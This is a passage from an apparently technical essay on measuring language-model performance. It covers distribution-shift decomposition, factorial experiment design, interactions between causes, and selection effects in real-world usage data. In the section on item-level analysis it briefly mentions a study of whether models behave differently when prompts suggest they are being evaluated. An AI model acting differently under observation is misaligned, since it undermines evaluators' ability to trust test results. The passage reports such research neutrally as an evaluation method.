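The change in average error is E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P]. Adding and subtracting the model's error on the shared inputs under each relation, E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q], splits this change into three:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] =
(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) — harder but familiar inputs
+ (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) — a changed relation between inputs and answers
+ (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]) — unfamiliar inputs

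Suppose that a model answers tax questions. Its old test has simple and complex questions. The new test, written after a change in the law, also has questions about foreign income. The figures are invented:

| | Share of old test | Share of new test | Share of S | Errors on old test | Errors on new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 75% | 25% | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| Complex | 25% | 25% | 40% | 40% | 45% |
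| Foreign income | 0% | 50% | 0% | – | 60% |

The model's error rate rises from 17.5% to 45%. With the shared mix of questions, it would be 22% under the old law and 27% under the new one. Of the 27.5-point rise, 4.5 points come from a larger share of complex questions, 5 from the new law and 18 from questions about foreign income.

Real inputs rarely fall into three neat groups, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which test an item came from. Assuming equal numbers of items from each test, an old item's weight in S is the probability that it came from the new test, and a new item's weight is the probability that it came from the old one. Items that are easy to classify correctly therefore get little weight. In the example, a simple old question gets a weight of 0.25 and a complex one 0.5. Multiplying these by their shares of the old test, 75% and 25%, and rescaling gives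 the 60:40 mix.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on census data from 2018. They trained a model in West Virginia to predict whether people had a job, without giving it their level of education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the fall to a changed relation between the inputs and employment, 1.4 to unfamiliar inputs and 0.8 to harder familiar ones, with standard errors of about one point. People in Maryland are more educated on average, which makes them more likely to have a job than people in West Virginia with the same recorded details. When the researchers retrained the model on West Virginians with education included, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

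The term for a changed relation therefore includes the effects of anything the analyst has not recorded. For example, a language model that has memorised the old questions will make more mistakes on new questions with the same recorded features. DISDE would attribute those extra mistakes to a changed relation, even though no correct answer has changed. The same would happen if the new questions were harder in a way the recorded features do not capture.

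The two kinds of changed input are also hard to separate. In another test, Cai and colleagues trained a model mainly on people aged 25 or under and applied it to people of all ages. Although the training data included some older people, DISDE still attributed 5.2 points to unfamiliar inputs and only 2.0 to harder familiar ones. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between these two terms can be arbitrary.

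The choice of features can also change the result. One test of DISDE used two models' internal representations of satellite images as the features. Both models had error rates about 7 percentage points higher on later images than on earlier ones. For the first, an ordinary model, DISDE attributed nearly all of the increase to changed inputs. The second had been trained to represent old and new images similarly, and DISDE attributed most of its increase to a changed relation between inputs and labels.

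To use DISDE, an analyst needs inputs from both distributions, the model's errors on both, features that capture what matters, and a reliable classifier. The method fails if the two sets share no inputs, because S is then empty. If they share only a few, those few determine the result. DISDE handles one pair of distributions at a time and works only for measures that are averages over items, which excludes, for example, a model's score on its worst group of users. It is also less useful when only the company has the training data. An evaluator can still compare an old benchmark with a new one, but "familiar" then means common in the old benchmark, not necessarily in training.

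### Crossing familiarity with difficulty

An evaluator who designs a test from the start can vary familiarity and difficulty separately. The simplest version has four groups of items. These figures are invented:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90% |
| Hard | 70% | 40% |

A test with only familiar easy items and unfamiliar hard ones would show a fall of 55 points, but not how much was due to difficulty and how much to unfamiliarity. Testing all four groups shows that the two factors interact, since unfamiliarity lowers scores by 5 points on easy items and 30 on hard ones. The measure of difficulty has to be comparable across familiar and unfamiliar items, so it can't be the failure rates of models that saw the same familiar items in training. The time humans take or the number of steps in each item would be better.

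*Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models* (2024), by Qi and colleagues, used a larger version of this design. They tested 28 models on 20 tasks at five levels of complexity, with familiar and unfamiliar inputs for each. The gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs was small on the simplest tasks, grew to a peak, then shrank on the most complex ones. Larger models reached the peak at higher complexity. The researchers took the peak as the point where a model relies most on methods that do not generalise.

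A peak of this kind can also appear when reliance on such methods stays constant. Suppose that familiarity always adds one log-odds unit in the Rasch model:

| Difficulty | Success on unfamiliar items | Success on familiar items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| Medium | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| High | 5% | 12% | 7 points |

The gap is small at both ends because scores near 0% or 100% have little room to differ. A more able model would have the same peak at a higher level of difficulty. To show that reliance on memory really peaks, an evaluator would need to show that the gap also changes on the log-odds scale. The 28 models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the positions of their peaks are out of date, but the same problem of interpretation would apply to newer models.

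Difficulty can itself put an item out of distribution, as when a model trained only on easy problems is tested on hard ones. To deal with this, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of every question in six benchmarks with the Rasch model, using published results from more than 4,000 models per benchmark. They sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest, fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each bin, and tested each copy on the other nine. They did this with seven Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

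Training usually helped most on bins close to the one a copy had trained on. The gains shrank on more distant bins, where some copies did worse than before fine-tuning. On the BBH reasoning tasks, copies trained on the hardest questions got worse at easy ones. A model that succeeds on hard problems may therefore still fail on easy ones, and Kordi and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only very hard questions leaves the easier range untested.

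Some earlier studies found that training on easy examples was nearly as good for hard problems as training on hard ones, and others found the reverse. Kordi and colleagues suggest that those studies judged difficulty by human standards such as school grade, which are only weakly related to how hard a question is for a language model. A "hard" set chosen this way would contain many questions that are easy for models. Most of the studies also used only two or three difficulty levels, so their training and test items may have been closer in difficulty than the labels implied.

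One limit of the design is that the bins are small, from about 76 to 1,200 questions, so larger training sets might generalise further. The hardest bins also probably contain unusually many questions with wrong answer keys, since able models fail those. Training on wrong answers could by itself make a model worse at easy questions. The researchers did not test any copy on its own bin, because that would have repeated its training questions, so the results include no purely in-distribution case. Many of the questions may also have been in the models' earlier general training data. Kordi and colleagues say that ruling this out would take questions written after every model's training cutoff.

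### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Another way to make a task unfamiliar is to keep the method and change a rule. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues did this with 11 tasks, including addition in base 9. You still add columns and carry, but the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. The sum 45 + 27 is 72 in base 10 and 73 in base 9, because 5 + 7 is twelve, or one nine and three left over. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was almost perfect in base 10 and much worse in base 9. Such tasks are called counterfactual because the model must work out what would follow if a usual assumption were false.

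The instruction states the base, so a new base changes the input without contradicting what the model learned. Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 simpler questions about the new rule, such as which number follows a given one in base 9, to check that it had understood the instruction.

Wrong answers can help identify the cause of a failure. A model that ignores the instruction will answer 72, while one that tries base 9 but makes a mistake might answer 63 or 83. Evaluators should leave out sums like 12 + 34, which is 46 in both bases, because a model can get them right by adding in base 10.

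A counterfactual task, such as arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10, may be harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity, so evaluators often use people as a control. Suppose people's accuracy drops from 98% on the usual version to 90% on the changed one, while a model's drops from 98% to 50%. If the change makes the task about equally harder for both, most of the model's 48-point drop must have another cause. But people are also more familiar with base 10, so part of their own drop comes from unfamiliarity. Subtracting their whole drop from the model's may therefore remove some of the effect that the evaluator wants to measure.

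In 2024, Lewis and Mitchell used this control with letter puzzles such as "abc becomes abd; what does ijk become?" They gave people and GPT models the same puzzles with the normal alphabet and with shuffled alphabets printed in the question. People did well throughout, while the models got much worse as the alphabets became less familiar. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability to draw analogies was less general than it had seemed.

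Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that a shuffled alphabet adds a second task, finding each letter's position in a list, which was easy for people but hard for language models of the time. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to find the positions, it did about as well as people. The human control had shown that the puzzles were still easy for people, but not that analogy was the only thing a model might find hard about them. An evaluator can control for the second task by asking the model for the positions alone, or by supplying them and leaving only the analogy. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so neither result describes current models, but a new counterfactual test would need the same control.

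### When the training data are secret

Outsiders do not know what most commercial models were trained on. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for tests that researchers describe as out-of-distribution without checking how they differ from the training data. An evaluator without that data can make the assumption safer in several ways, but each leaves some uncertainty.

One way to guard against memorisation is to keep the test items private. ARC Prize has published some of the games in ARC-AGI-3 and keeps others private for its official scores, so memorised solutions to the public games cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's results in either official harness.

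However, a developer can still train a model on the public games and thousands of imitations, and success on the private games would then show less about how the model handles an unfamiliar kind of problem. Testing a commercial model also sends the private games to its developer's computers, so they stay private only if the developer does not keep them for training.

Evaluators can also use items dated after the training data ended, but they can't control what else changed in the meantime. Hupkes and colleagues class such differences as naturally occurring and contrast them with generated data, where the experimenter decides exactly how the training and test sets differ. A test with invented rules, such as a made-up language explained in the prompt, comes close to that level of control. The model cannot have been trained on that language, but it may have been trained on many other made-up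 languages, and success with a small artificial language may not carry over to real tasks.

Experimenters who train a model from scratch know what it has seen because they choose all its training data. In 2018, Lake and Baroni trained small networks to turn simple commands, such as "walk twice", into actions, using a dataset called SCAN. When they split the commands at random into training and test sets, the network got over 99% of the test commands right. They then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on the other verbs in many combinations, and tested them on commands such as "jump twice". The best network got about 1% right. It had nearly perfect in-distribution results without learning a rule for "twice" that worked with every verb.

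In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained another network on many small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing, and it got nearly all of the new "jump" commands right. Its training had made combining a newly learned word with known ones a familiar kind of task. The same test can therefore be out-of-distribution for one model and in-distribution for another, depending on how each was trained. Results from small networks show what a kind of training can produce, but not what happened inside a much larger commercial model.

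### Allowing for differences nobody measured

Where the training data remain secret, an evaluator can ask how large the effect of unrecorded differences would have to be to change a conclusion. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, provide a formula for this. They start with the usual way of predicting a model's error on new items, which gives more weight to old items that resemble the new ones. The prediction is wrong if the two sets also differ in ways that the analyst's features do not capture. Lin and colleagues show that:

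|predicted error − true error| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The analyst can calculate two of these from the data. σ is the typical size of the differences in error between items after accounting for the recorded features, and ν grows as the two sets become less alike on those features. The other three describe the missing variables. C_Y is how much of the unexplained error these variables would account for, C_D is how much they would add to the measured difference between the sets, and ρ is how closely these two effects are correlated.

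If σ is 0.4 and ν is 1.25, their product is 0.5. An analyst who assumes that the other three factors multiply to 0.2 gets a maximum mistake of 0.1, so a predicted error rate of 25% could be as high as 35%. No amount of data from the old items can establish the 0.2. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing it by hiding a feature the analyst has, measuring how much difference that makes, and assuming that the missing variables matter about as much.

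One test of the approach used GPT-4.1 and MATH, a set of competition problems that the model had probably met in training, along with two altered versions of the set. One version changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the logic of the problems. The usual prediction overestimated the model's score on both versions, and by more on the one with new logic. According to the formula, the missing variables also had to be much stronger for that version to account for the true scores.

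The formula shares the strengths and weaknesses of other methods of this kind. It replaces a prediction that is probably too confident with a range, and it requires the analyst to state an otherwise hidden assumption. But the range will cover almost any result if the analyst allows the missing variables to be strong enough. The formula also assumes that every kind of new item has some chance of appearing among the old ones, which is doubtful for problems with new logic. It does not identify the missing variables. GPT-4.1 may have done worse on the altered problems because it remembered the originals or because the new logic was harder, and both explanations fit the same value of ρ · C_Y · C_D.

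## Varying the factors independently: experiments that support a causal claim

An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity in GPT-4.1's results on the altered problems by running a new experiment that sets each factor separately. A crossed, or full factorial, design includes every combination of factor levels.

Suppose that two models, A and B, run in the same harness and attempt the same easy and hard items, both with and without a hint. The figures are invented:

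| | Easy, no hint | Hard, no hint | Easy, with hint | Hard, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 95% | 70% |
| Model B | 80% | 20% | 90% | 65% |
| A's lead in points | 10 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

A leads in all four conditions. But if one team had tested A only on hard items without the hint, and another had tested B only on easy items with it, A would have scored 40% and B 90%. B would have appeared to lead by 50 points.

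With the full table, we can average each factor's effect over the other two. A succeeds 73.75% of the time and B 63.75%, a difference of 10 points. The hint raises average success by 22.5 points, from 57.5% to 80%. Success is 88.75% on easy items and 48.75% on hard ones, a difference of 40 points.

These averages leave out the interactions. On hard items, the hint adds 30 points to A's success rate and 45 to B's, which cuts A's lead from 20 points to 5.

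### Designing the experiment

Each step in the design removes a different reason to doubt the result:

| Step | In the example | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| State the causal question | Does the hint raise success, and does it help both models equally? | Evaluators cannot choose the comparison after seeing the results |
| Choose factors and levels | Two models, two levels of difficulty, hint or no hint | Every effect refers to stated conditions |
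| Fix difficulty in advance | Sort items by how long they take people | "Hard" does not just mean that these models failed |
| Combine all levels | Run all eight combinations on the same items | No factor varies together with another |
| Repeat runs | Attempt each item several times in each condition | Analysts can tell interaction from chance |
| Analyse by item | Estimate a separate effect for each item | A few unusual items cannot pass for a general effect |

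*Causality can systematically address* (2025), a position paper on evaluating large models, recommends stating causal assumptions explicitly and deriving precise hypotheses from them. In the example, one assumption is that hints are equally informative on easy and hard items. If the hints for hard items give away more of the answer, the experiment will overstate how much hard items benefit from a hint of a given quality.

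Unlike the other two factors, difficulty can't be varied while the item stays the same. An evaluator can add a hint to any item, or give any item to either model, but can't make an easy item hard without changing it. The hard items may also be longer or cover other subjects, so the 40-point difference includes the effect of everything else that differs between the two sets. Matching the items reduces these other differences. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses the same mathematics problems in every language, so its analysis can separate the effect of the language from the difficulty of the problem.

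Repeated runs matter most for estimating interactions, as the comparisons of harnesses showed. The statistician Gelman gives an example with five treatments at eight airports. Each treatment is measured only once at each airport, so the interaction becomes part of the error term.

Interactions also take more data to detect than average effects. If each success rate for hard items comes from 100 independent attempts, A's average lead is 12.5 points, give or take 9 (a 95% interval). The hint's effect on that lead is 15 points, give or take 18, so it could be zero. Reducing that margin to 9 points would require four times as many attempts.

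Analysing results by item prevents evaluators from overstating how much evidence they have. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested whether models act differently when a prompt suggests that they are being evaluated. It crossed four models, six languages and five versions of the cue, giving 120 responses to each prompt. For harmful prompts, responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.45. By the standard formula, 120 such responses provide about as much information on the overall average as two responses to different prompts. Comparisons between conditions are less affected, because each prompt appears in every condition and differences between prompts largely cancel out.

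*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) applies most of these steps to training. It crosses two kinds of grammatical evidence in a model's first language with three overlap conditions and four first languages. Each of the 24 combinations has three training runs, which makes 72 models. The analysis then estimates:

P(success) = σ(μ_c + a_i + b_r)

Here μ_c is the level for combination c, a_i is how easy item i is, and b_r is the effect specific to training run r. Without b_r, an analyst might mistake one lucky training run for an effect of the language.

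### When cells are missing

Suppose that the evaluators of A and B save money by running only four of the eight combinations:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% (hint) | 40% (no hint) |
| Model B | 80% (no hint) | 65% (hint) |

This comparison favors B, even though each model gets one easy set, one hard set and one hint. The hint adds 37.5 points on hard items but only 7.5 on easy ones, and B gets it on the hard set. As a result, B averages 72.5% and A 67.5%. The other four combinations would favor A instead, putting it ahead by 25 points.

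Statisticians deliberately run such fractions of a full design when they have reason to think the interactions are small. If the interactions are large, as here, the average effects from the fraction can be badly wrong, and nothing in the four results would reveal the error.

Cells can also be missing because of how the models behave. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) crossed ten models with two prompting styles and three wordings of each. It analysed only 57 of the 60 combinations because two small models, when prompted to reason step by step, answered most questions directly. Excluding these combinations makes sense for studying the effect of reasoning, but it limits the comparison to models that complied. Including them would measure the effect of asking for reasoning, which someone writing a prompt may want to know.

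### Whether factors interact depends on the scale

The hint changes A's lead by different amounts on different scales:

| | Easy, no hint | Easy, with hint | Hard, no hint | Hard, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead in percentage points | 10 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| A's lead in log-odds | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| B's failures for each failure by A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

On easy items, the hint halves A's lead over B in percentage points but barely changes it in log-odds. B fails exactly twice as often as A with or without the hint, so the ratio of failure rates shows no interaction. All three descriptions are correct. A company that pays for each failed task would use percentage points, because the hint halves the number of failures it avoids by choosing A. An analyst fitting a Rasch model would use log-odds and find almost no interaction.

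The interaction on hard items depends less on the choice of scale, because A's lead shrinks on all three scales. A different scale could still make A's lead the same in every condition, but it would have to treat the step from 65% to 70% as equal to the step from 20% to 40%. When two models swap ranks, as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra did between the OpenHands and PI harnesses, no scale that preserves the order of scores can remove the interaction.

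Much of this disagreement between scales comes from ceilings, since scores near 100% have little room to rise. Guessing also creates a floor. A model guessing among four options scores about 25%, so removing useful information cannot lower its score much further.

Converting to log-odds does not recover information lost to a ceiling effect. If a model passes all 20 easy items, its true success rate could plausibly be 86% or 99.9%, which are 1.8 and 6.9 in log-odds. A hint could greatly change the model's true log-odds of success without changing its observed score. Evaluators therefore learn most about interactions from items that the models pass perhaps 20% to 80% of the time in every condition.

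### Whether interacting causes have shares

On hard items, B passes 20% without the hint and A passes 70% with it. How much of this 50-point difference we attribute to the model depends on which factor we change first. If we switch from B to A first, the switch adds 20 points and the hint then adds 30. If we add the hint first, the hint adds 45 points and the switch then adds only 5. The table gives no reason to prefer either order.

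Lewontin (1974) made this argument about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But when one man only prepares mortar and the other does all the bricklaying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick would not tell us how much of the wall each man built. Lewontin concluded that we can divide an outcome among its causes only if they act independently.

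Scientists usually get round this by dividing the variation between cases instead of the outcome itself. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question, and that the answer depends on the mix of cases. With equal numbers of runs by A and B on hard items, the variation in expected success divides as follows:

| Share of runs with the hint | Due to the model | Due to the hint | Interaction |
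|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| 10% | 39% | 58% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% | 87% | 3% |

The models and the hint are the same in every row. The hint seems unimportant in the first row only because evaluators rarely gave it.

Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance. Suppose 95% of runs include the hint, and the evaluators standardise by never giving it. The variance of the success rates rises from 78 to 100, because A and B differ by 20 points without the hint and by only 5 with it.

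Lewontin thought that researchers should instead study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The table of success rates for A and B is a small example of this kind of table. The curves that Voudouris and colleagues use to define a capability serve a similar purpose.

Northcott extends Lewontin's argument, calling analysis of variance ill suited to measuring the strength of causes. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between an effect and a measurable factor. Similarly, we can conclude from the 10-point effect of the model that A does better than B, but not whether the cause is A's size, its training data or something else that a developer could change.

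One reply to Lewontin is to report effects under stated conditions, such as "A leads by 20 points on hard items without a hint", instead of assigning each factor a share of the result. Readers can then check whether the conditions match their own. The drawback is length, since ten factors with two levels each have 1,024 combinations.

Another reply is to average over a stated range of conditions. A's average lead is 10 points if easy and hard items, with and without hints, count equally, but 12 points for a user who never gives hints and whose tasks are 80% easy. Generalizability theory also depends on a stated range, because its reliability figures describe how consistent rankings would be across similar tasks and harnesses.

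An average can hide effects that run in opposite directions. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) varied the language of a moral story and the language in which models reasoned about it. Reasoning in Chinese made the models' verdicts more lenient on average. The language of the story had an average effect near zero because Chinese stories made some models more lenient and others harsher. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* found the same problem with its average language effects, so it also reported the effects for each model. A near-zero average is weak evidence that a factor has no effect, unless the effects for individual models are also small.

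### Changing the questions by rule

Evaluators can also intervene on the items themselves. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Evaluation of Large Language Models from a Causal Perspective*, altered the questions in existing benchmarks to find out how much of a model's success depended on their original form. They used fixed rules because questions rewritten by a language model can favour that model. In their tests, a model was more often confident that the original answer still fitted a question it had rewritten, even though the other models agreed that the answer no longer fitted.

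Their method, Unbiased Evaluator, applies a random combination of changes to each multiple-choice question:

| Change | What else it may change |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the options | Which option comes first, if the model favours a position |
| Label the options with numbers instead of letters | The form of the answer |
| Add an unrelated second question | The length of the item, and the work of finding the relevant question |
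| Allow the reply "N" for no correct answer | The number of possible answers |
| Replace options, sometimes including the right one | How easily the model can rule out the wrong options |
| Turn four options into four true-or-false statements | The number of judgements the model has to make |

All seven main models scored lower on the altered questions, by 12 to 21 points on MMLU and 5 to 22 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are dated. The altered questions also removed a ceiling effect. The larger Qwen1.5 models all scored above 90% on the original ARC-Challenge. On the altered version, scores kept rising from the 32-billion-parameter model to the 110-billion one.

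Nine people checked 500 altered questions and judged more than 99% of the new answers correct. This shows that the changes rarely made a question invalid, but the check didn't measure whether they changed its difficulty. An item with four true-or-false statements, like one with ten additions, gives a model more chances to make a mistake. When Chen and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on each type of change separately, the true-or-false version lowered its score the most.

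Chen and colleagues treat even the slight drops in score after shuffling or relabelling the options as strong evidence of contamination. A preference for certain positions or labels could produce the same drops in a model that had never seen the questions. Applying the same changes to newly written questions would help to distinguish contamination from such a preference.

The changes do not form a fully crossed design. Replacing the right answer makes sense only if the model may reply that there is no right answer, so the effect of the replacement can be measured only when that reply is allowed. The method also never combines the true-or-false version with other changes.

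### Supplying an intermediate answer

A wrong final answer can result from an error in any earlier step. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, which defined capability by setting the state of a task's prerequisites, tests this with a benchmark called CADET. Researchers at Google divided ten visual tasks into 46 sub-tasks and wrote down which depend on which. To judge a pedestrian's direction from a car, for example, a model has to locate the pedestrian and work out which way the camera is facing. For each sub-task, they measured:

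Capability = P(success | do(earlier answers = a))

The state *a* is correct, incorrect or not supplied, and "do" means that the experimenter sets it. Observing which steps a model gets right would be less informative, because pictures in which the model finds the camera's direction may be clearer in general, and their clarity could also explain its success on the final question.

The averages for 12 models, on sub-tasks that depend on earlier ones, were:

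| Type of sub-task | Nothing supplied | Correct answers supplied | Incorrect answers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | 45% |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 44% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 41% |
| Cognitive (such as counting and causal reasoning) | 41% | 72% | 45% |

Cognitive sub-tasks looked hardest when the models worked alone, but giving the models correct answers to the earlier steps removed 54% of the errors on them. Most of the errors on spatial and temporal sub-tasks remained, so more of the weakness there comes from those sub-tasks themselves, or from something the researchers did not count as a prerequisite.

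The step that most limits a model's success on the final question is not always the one it does worst. In one example, supplying the answer to a single step raised success on the final question from 27% to 65%, although the model was less accurate on another step. The researchers express this gain as a share of the original failures, which gives (0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or 52%. On average, supplying the most useful single answer achieved 84% of the gain from supplying the answers to every step.

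These shares do not add up to 100%, as Lewontin would have expected. In a task about counting musical notes, supplying any one of the three earlier answers alone recovered 51% to 59% of the failures. Yet when the model had all three, withholding any one turned at most 16% of the successes into failures. The answers partly substitute for one another, so there is no single figure for how much of the failure each step caused.

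Incorrect answers lowered success on perception and spatial sub-tasks for all 12 models, but raised it on cognitive sub-tasks for 10 of them. Wrong information should not help, which suggests that the intervention changes more than whether the model has the earlier answer. It also shows the model which questions are relevant. The wrong numbers were deliberately close to the right ones, so they may still have narrowed the range of plausible answers.

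To check this, the researchers tested two models, adding the intervention one part at a time. Average success was 53% with nothing supplied, 58% with only the earlier questions, 71% with questions and written answers, and 74% with marks drawn on the image as well. About a quarter of the gain came from the questions alone. In a maze task, the question at every step was which exit is correct, so an earlier answer would have given away the final one. The researchers supplied the path so far instead.

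*CausalVerify* (2026) uses a similar substitution to test how well models analyse data for causal effects. Supplying a correct design for the analysis raised the success rate from 15.0% to 51.5%. Choosing a design was therefore a major obstacle, but nearly half of the attempts still failed later. The researchers also supplied conventions for carrying out the design, which may explain part of the gain. Claude models had helped construct the reference designs, and two of the nine tested models were also Claude models, so the researchers also report the comparison without those two.

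Testing every combination of three states for each of k earlier answers takes 3ᵏ runs per item, or 729 when k is six. CADET reduces this to 3 + 6k, or 39, by changing one answer at a time while the others all share one state. This leaves out most mixed combinations, such as two correct answers and four incorrect ones, and so misses some interactions between answers. Preparing the items took more than 130 human annotators, who discarded 22% of the candidates, often because an intermediate step had no clear answer. The results may therefore not hold for tasks whose intermediate steps have less clear answers.

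### Varying the whole evaluation

*Beyond Benchmarks*, which reported swings from near zero to about 90%, treats the dataset, prompting method, decoding settings, and software and hardware as parts of one system. It uses a factorial design to estimate their separate effects and interactions. It also generates new and altered questions to test whether success depends on the original wording.

BenchCouncil's *LLM Evaluatology*, a leaderboard based on this approach, varies ten components. Even with two settings for each, running 500 items three times in every combination would take more than 1.5 million attempts per model, so the leaderboard samples combinations instead. If every model runs on the same random sample of combinations, the model remains crossed with the other factors, and the average difference between two models is a fair estimate for the range sampled. Estimating how particular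 settings interact would take a much larger sample.

BenchCouncil describes the results as rankings of "intrinsic LLM capability". That goes further than the design supports, since the same project finds that changing the settings can reverse a ranking. When that happens, the average order depends on which settings the evaluators include and how often they sample each. A developer whose product always gives models room to reason would learn little from settings that allow only short answers.

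## Attributing success in real use, where people choose the tasks

In a crossed experiment, evaluators decide which system attempts which item and with what help. In everyday work, users choose which tasks to delegate and to which system, supply context, correct mistakes along the way, and sometimes give up without leaving a record of the failure. All of these choices can depend on how hard the task is and how good the system is.

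Suppose that a company has two systems, and that its staff know which is stronger and send it most of the hard work. With some invented figures:

| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Tasks it receives | Recorded success | Success with an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger system | 95% | 60% | 20 easy, 80 hard | 67% | 77.5% |
| Weaker system | 90% | 40% | 80 easy, 20 hard | 80% | 65% |

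The system that does worse on both kinds of task has the better record, as when two companies each test on their own items. If the two kinds of task are weighted equally, as they are in the company's 200 tasks overall, the stronger system is 12.5 points ahead. No one has to make a mistake for this reversal to happen, and the stronger system's record looks worse as staff get better at matching tasks to systems.

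Missing failures distort a record in the other direction, by raising the success rate. Suppose a system would succeed on 40 of 100 long tasks, and users correctly foresee 30 of the 60 failures and do those tasks themselves. The recorded success rate is then 40 out of 70, or 57%. The rate would be the same if users tried all 100 tasks and 30 of the failures went unrecorded.

### How people match tasks to systems

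Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. The March 2026 edition reports that paying users of the chat product chose Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors' tasks (Anthropic, 2026). For each extra $10 in the hourly wage that a task normally earns, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points. Among customers who connect their own software to the models through the API, it rose by 2.8 points. Wages are only a rough guide to difficulty, but this pattern of choosing the stronger model for harder tasks is what produces the reversal.

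People also differ in whether they use AI at all. In an experiment with four tasks, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that 17.5% of participants used AI for every task and 20.7% for none. Among the rest, more people favoured AI for the difficult versions of tasks than for the easy ones. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) similarly points out that measuring how exposed occupations are to AI from one platform's logs mixes what AI can do with which occupations the platform's users have.

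A product's design affects which tasks it receives. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), people give work to GitHub's Copilot agent by assigning it a written issue, while Devin, a rival coding agent, can explore a codebase and pick up tasks through Slack or a web page. The two agents would probably have different success rates even if both used the same model.

### Why success lasts longer in usage data than in tests

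In the January 2026 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues analysed a million conversations from the chat product Claude.ai and a million API exchanges, all from one week in November 2025. Claude read each transcript, judged whether the task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed without AI. It judged 67% of the conversations and 49% of the API exchanges successful. The researchers checked the method against human ratings of a small set of transcripts and claim only that it gets the direction of differences right.

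Success fell as tasks got longer. In the API data, it went from around 60% for tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai it fell much more slowly, and the extrapolated line reached 50% at about 19 hours. METR's time horizon, measured on a fixed set of tasks, was about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after the sample ended.

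Appel and colleagues see selection as the fundamental difference. METR assigns the tasks, while users may never bring Claude the tasks they expect it to fail. On Claude.ai, users can also split a long task into steps and correct Claude after each one, so the 19 hours partly measure what the users can do. Such corrections can't explain the API results, because each API record is a single request and reply. But some of those records come from the middle of a longer job, and completing one step is easier than completing the whole job.

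The measurements differ too, since the times in the usage data are Claude's estimates. The 19-hour figure is also sensitive to small changes in the line's slope, because the line is so flat. If success starts at 67% and falls by one point per hour, it reaches 50% at 17 hours, but if it falls by 1.5 points per hour, it reaches 50% at about 11 hours.

A better model might not lengthen this kind of horizon. Appel and colleagues note that users may respond to a better model by bringing harder versions of the same tasks. The success rate could therefore stay flat over time even if models improved a lot.

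### The user's part in a success

A later report, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Its strictest measure, verified success, counts a session only if Claude judges that the user achieved the goal and finds at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests or saved code that matches the work.

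| User's expertise in the task | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separate users in software jobs from the rest. Users who knew the subject were about twice as likely to reach verified success as novices using the same product. Novices also gave up more often. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

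The expertise ratings may exaggerate this effect. Claude rated each user's expertise from the same transcript it used to judge success. It based the rating partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user may look less expert just because the session went badly. The definition of success also matters. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, and Anthropic suggests they may simply be more likely to tell Claude when they have what they wanted.

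Transcripts end before the work is put to use, so researchers cannot tell from them whether anyone kept the code. Anthropic began surveying users in April 2026. It published the first results in the June edition of its Index, where it acknowledged that it previously could not see Claude's effects outside the sessions (Anthropic, 2026).

### Pull requests from coding agents

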